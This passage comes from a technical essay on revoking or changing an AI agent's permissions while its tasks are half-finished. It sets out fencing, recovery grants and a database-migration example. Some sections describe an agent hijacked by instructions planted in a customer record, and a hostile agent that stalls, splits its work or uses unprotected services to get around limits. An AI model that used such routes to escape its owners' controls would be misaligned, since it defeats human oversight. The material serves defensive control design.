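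Undoing an action can fail even when the compensation itself works. In another of their examples, the agent successfully withdraws an offer, but a supplier has already acted on it, and no compensation can undo what the supplier did.

Recovery authority has the least downside when the second effect, *b*, is narrow and harmless, such as closing one firewall rule. It is a poor choice when *b* is what the owner wants to prevent, such as a second payment to a supplier suspected of fraud. In that case, the owner has to accept an unfinished unit.

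### The change procedure

This procedure combines the guarantees for an ordinary change:

1. **Classify the change.** Separate what it tightens from what it widens, and record whether anyone suspects the agent. A permission can also lapse without an edit to the policy. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, for example, an agent can lose authority because a change in its surroundings invalidates the evidence that supported it. Treat this as a tightening.
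2. **Compare it with the open units.** For each unit, list the permissions it has used and those it still needs, and look for any that the change affects.
3. **Fence.** Make every enforcement point refuse what the new version forbids, except for named steps that open units need in order to finish or get back to a safe state. Let no new unit start under the old rules.
4. **Settle the open units.** Choose whether to finish each one, undo it or hand it to a person. Set a deadline and a maximum number of excepted effects.
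5. **Notify.** Tell the agent and the people affected what has changed, and cancel waiting requests that the new version forbids.
6. **Confirm.** Collect a confirmation from every enforcement point. Report the tightening complete only when all have answered and no unit still holds an exception. Then apply any widening, to new requests only.

The agent should be told about new rules even when the fence works, because an agent that doesn't know them also fails to do what they now allow. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on policies that changed. Agents that worked from a saved copy of the old policy violated the current policy in 120 of 240 evaluations and took none of the 120 actions it authorized. Agents that reread the policy violated it once and took all 120 authorized actions. The program should therefore have the agent make a new proposal under the current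 rules instead of resubmitting the old one.

### The database move, from the change to the end

The agent has just finished step 4 when the owner withdraws its permission over network settings and requires human approval for deletions. Before step 2, the firewall service issued a recovery grant that permits only closing the rule the agent was about to open.

1. Both changes are tightenings, and the owner has no reason to suspect the agent. The owner submits them separately so that one doesn't hold up the other.
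2. The open unit runs from step 2 to step 7. It involves no deletions, so the approval requirement can apply at once. It has used the network permission and still needs it for step 7.
3. The database server starts refusing unapproved deletions. The firewall service refuses everything the agent requests except closing the named rule. It also stops accepting the token issued that morning, so the agent can't get around the change with a shell script.
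4. The owner decides to let the unit finish, since both versions allow steps 5 and 6 and the recovery grant covers step 7. The deadline is two hours. If the agent hasn't switched the application by then, a program will make the old database writable again and close the firewall rule.
5. At the agent's next tool call, its program reports that it may no longer change network settings, apart from closing this rule, and that deletions need approval. The program repeats the relevant part at steps 7 and 8, in case a summary has dropped it.
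6. Both services confirm that they have installed the new version. The agent copies the orders, switches the application and closes the rule, which uses up the recovery grant. The firewall service reports that nothing else is pending under the old permission, and the system reports the change complete.

The agent then asks to delete the old copy. After a person compares the two databases and approves, the database server deletes the old one. The move is finished, the application works and the firewall is closed.

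The conflict in the proof did not arise, because the new version allowed the one closing that the unit needed. Nothing the new version forbade took effect after the fence. The old version allowed every step from 2 to 7, so the unit also ran as if wholly under that version. Meeting both conditions required an exception to the ban on network changes, for a single action that left the system safer.

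### The same move with a suspected agent

Suppose the owner learns after step 4 that one of the customer records contained an attacker's instructions and that the agent may be following them. The fence has to come first, because the agent could keep acting while the owner works out which permissions each unit still needs.

1. **Fence.** Every enforcement point refuses all effects under the agent's grants, including those it has passed to helpers. The issuer cancels both the access tokens and the refresh tokens. The database server stops the copying job and any other job the agent started.
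2. **Classify and compare.** The owner records an emergency stop. The services' own logs, not the agent's account of its work, establish what is open: the firewall rule, the read-only setting on the old database, and a copy that has customers but no orders.
3. **Settle.** A simple program with a fixed script takes over the recovery grants. It closes the firewall rule first, because an attacker might be using it, and then makes the old database writable. It keeps the copied records as evidence.
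4. **Notify.** The alert goes to the owner, the security team and anyone else who has given this agent a grant. The agent gets only refusals, without any explanation of what the owner knows.
5. **Confirm.** The firewall service and the old database server confirm within seconds, but the new machine doesn't answer. The verdict stays "indeterminate". The closed firewall rule already separates that machine from the old database, and the owner cuts its other connections until somebody has inspected it.

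The application works as it did before the move, and the company has lost some hours of copying. Another agent can restart the move with its own grants. But if the attacker controlled the new machine, the attacker already has the customer records, and revoking permissions can't get them back.

This run gives up completion and one version per unit. It keeps a way to safety, but takes it out of the agent's hands.

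### Which guarantees to give up

| Guarantee | Emergency stop | Ordinary tightening | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Limited leftovers | Keep, with *k* as low as possible | Relax, so that open units can settle | Not needed |
| One version per unit | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| A way to safety | Keep, without the agent | Keep | Keep |
| One justification | Keep | Keep | Keep |
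| Confirmed completion | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| No revival | Keep | Keep | Keep |

In an emergency, the owner must not delay stopping the agent in order to prepare a safe recovery. If nobody reserved recovery authority in advance, the owner should stop the agent anyway and repair the damage by hand.

For an ordinary tightening of permissions, the owner should relax the limit on effects still produced under the old rules. After fixing their number and a deadline, the owner can allow the few that open units need. If a unit can't finish within those limits, the owner should undo it or hand it to a person.

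A change that widens permissions doesn't need confirmed completion, because an enforcement point that lags behind only refuses something the new rules allow. Units that are already open should stay under the old version to prevent combinations like the exported customer records and the outside mail. *Agenra* shows that an early step can use up the widened permission and leave none for a later step that needs it, so the owner should still check that each unit can reach a safe state.

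Iskander and colleagues also match the guarantee to the application. They recommend checking each operation locally and again at commit for a university's event calendar, whose rules rarely change. For a sales database whose staff often move between regions, they recommend rechecking all earlier operations whenever the policy changes, because a wrong decision could leak customers' data.

### Cost, unlisted routes and stalling

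The computing overhead is modest. On one computer, Liu and colleagues' monitoring program usually took little more than a millisecond to check eight gateways and 225 calls. Recording confirmations from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds, which is acceptable for a change that happens a few times a day. Reliable delivery adds more overhead. In their simulations of an operator who withheld revocations from some gateways, a design with an independent repair route allowed 0.9 stale calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways polled a log, but it needed about eight messages per gateway instead of six. When the operator withheld more, the repair design exceeded the message limit the researchers had set in advance.

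The larger burden is the human work of marking the units, defining the safe states and writing the recovery steps. Most of an agent's tasks don't need this. An agent that reads files and drafts a report has no unit that could be left half-finished, so an owner can reserve this work for tasks that leave systems in a bad state when they stop halfway. Wei and Xiong similarly reserve the strictest treatment, fresh human approval, for effects that nobody can practically reverse.

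A more serious objection is that real agents can reach services that no enforcement point covers. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 reachable servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, about 41% of which exposed tools without authentication. Even a cooperative service has no standard way to describe what it can do. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools offered through the protocol. The protocol's standard labels can mark a tool as destructive or safe to repeat, but they can't describe how to undo a call, check whether it succeeded, or hold it back.

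The guarantees can't cover such routes, so an owner has to close them or state plainly that they are excluded. For the remaining services, Zhou and Zhang suggest basing the recovery rules on what each service can do. Cancelling pending requests helps limit leftovers, detecting duplicates makes it safe to retry a step while settling a unit, and reporting outcomes supplies evidence for confirmed completion. If a service can do none of these, an agent should use it only for work outside any unit.

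A hostile agent could also exploit the settling period by stalling, or by opening many units before a change so that each one gets an exception. Twenty open units with three excepted steps each would allow sixty effects after the fence. Wei and Xiong point out the same weakness in budgets, where an agent that splits its work into *n* tasks can reach *nB* in total. They propose a limit across all the tasks that one person or organization has authorized, and an owner can limit the total number of exceptions in the same way. The deadline prevents stalling, as long as the program around the agent sets it.

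These limits don't help if an excepted or permitted step is itself harmful. In the ordinary run, the agent keeps copying orders for up to two more hours. If it secretly worked for an attacker who controlled the new machine, it would be giving the attacker those orders with the owner's approval. An owner with real doubts about the agent should therefore choose the emergency run. In the database move, stopping an honest agent by mistake would waste some hours of copying, but the company could lose its order records if the agent were dishonest and allowed to continue.
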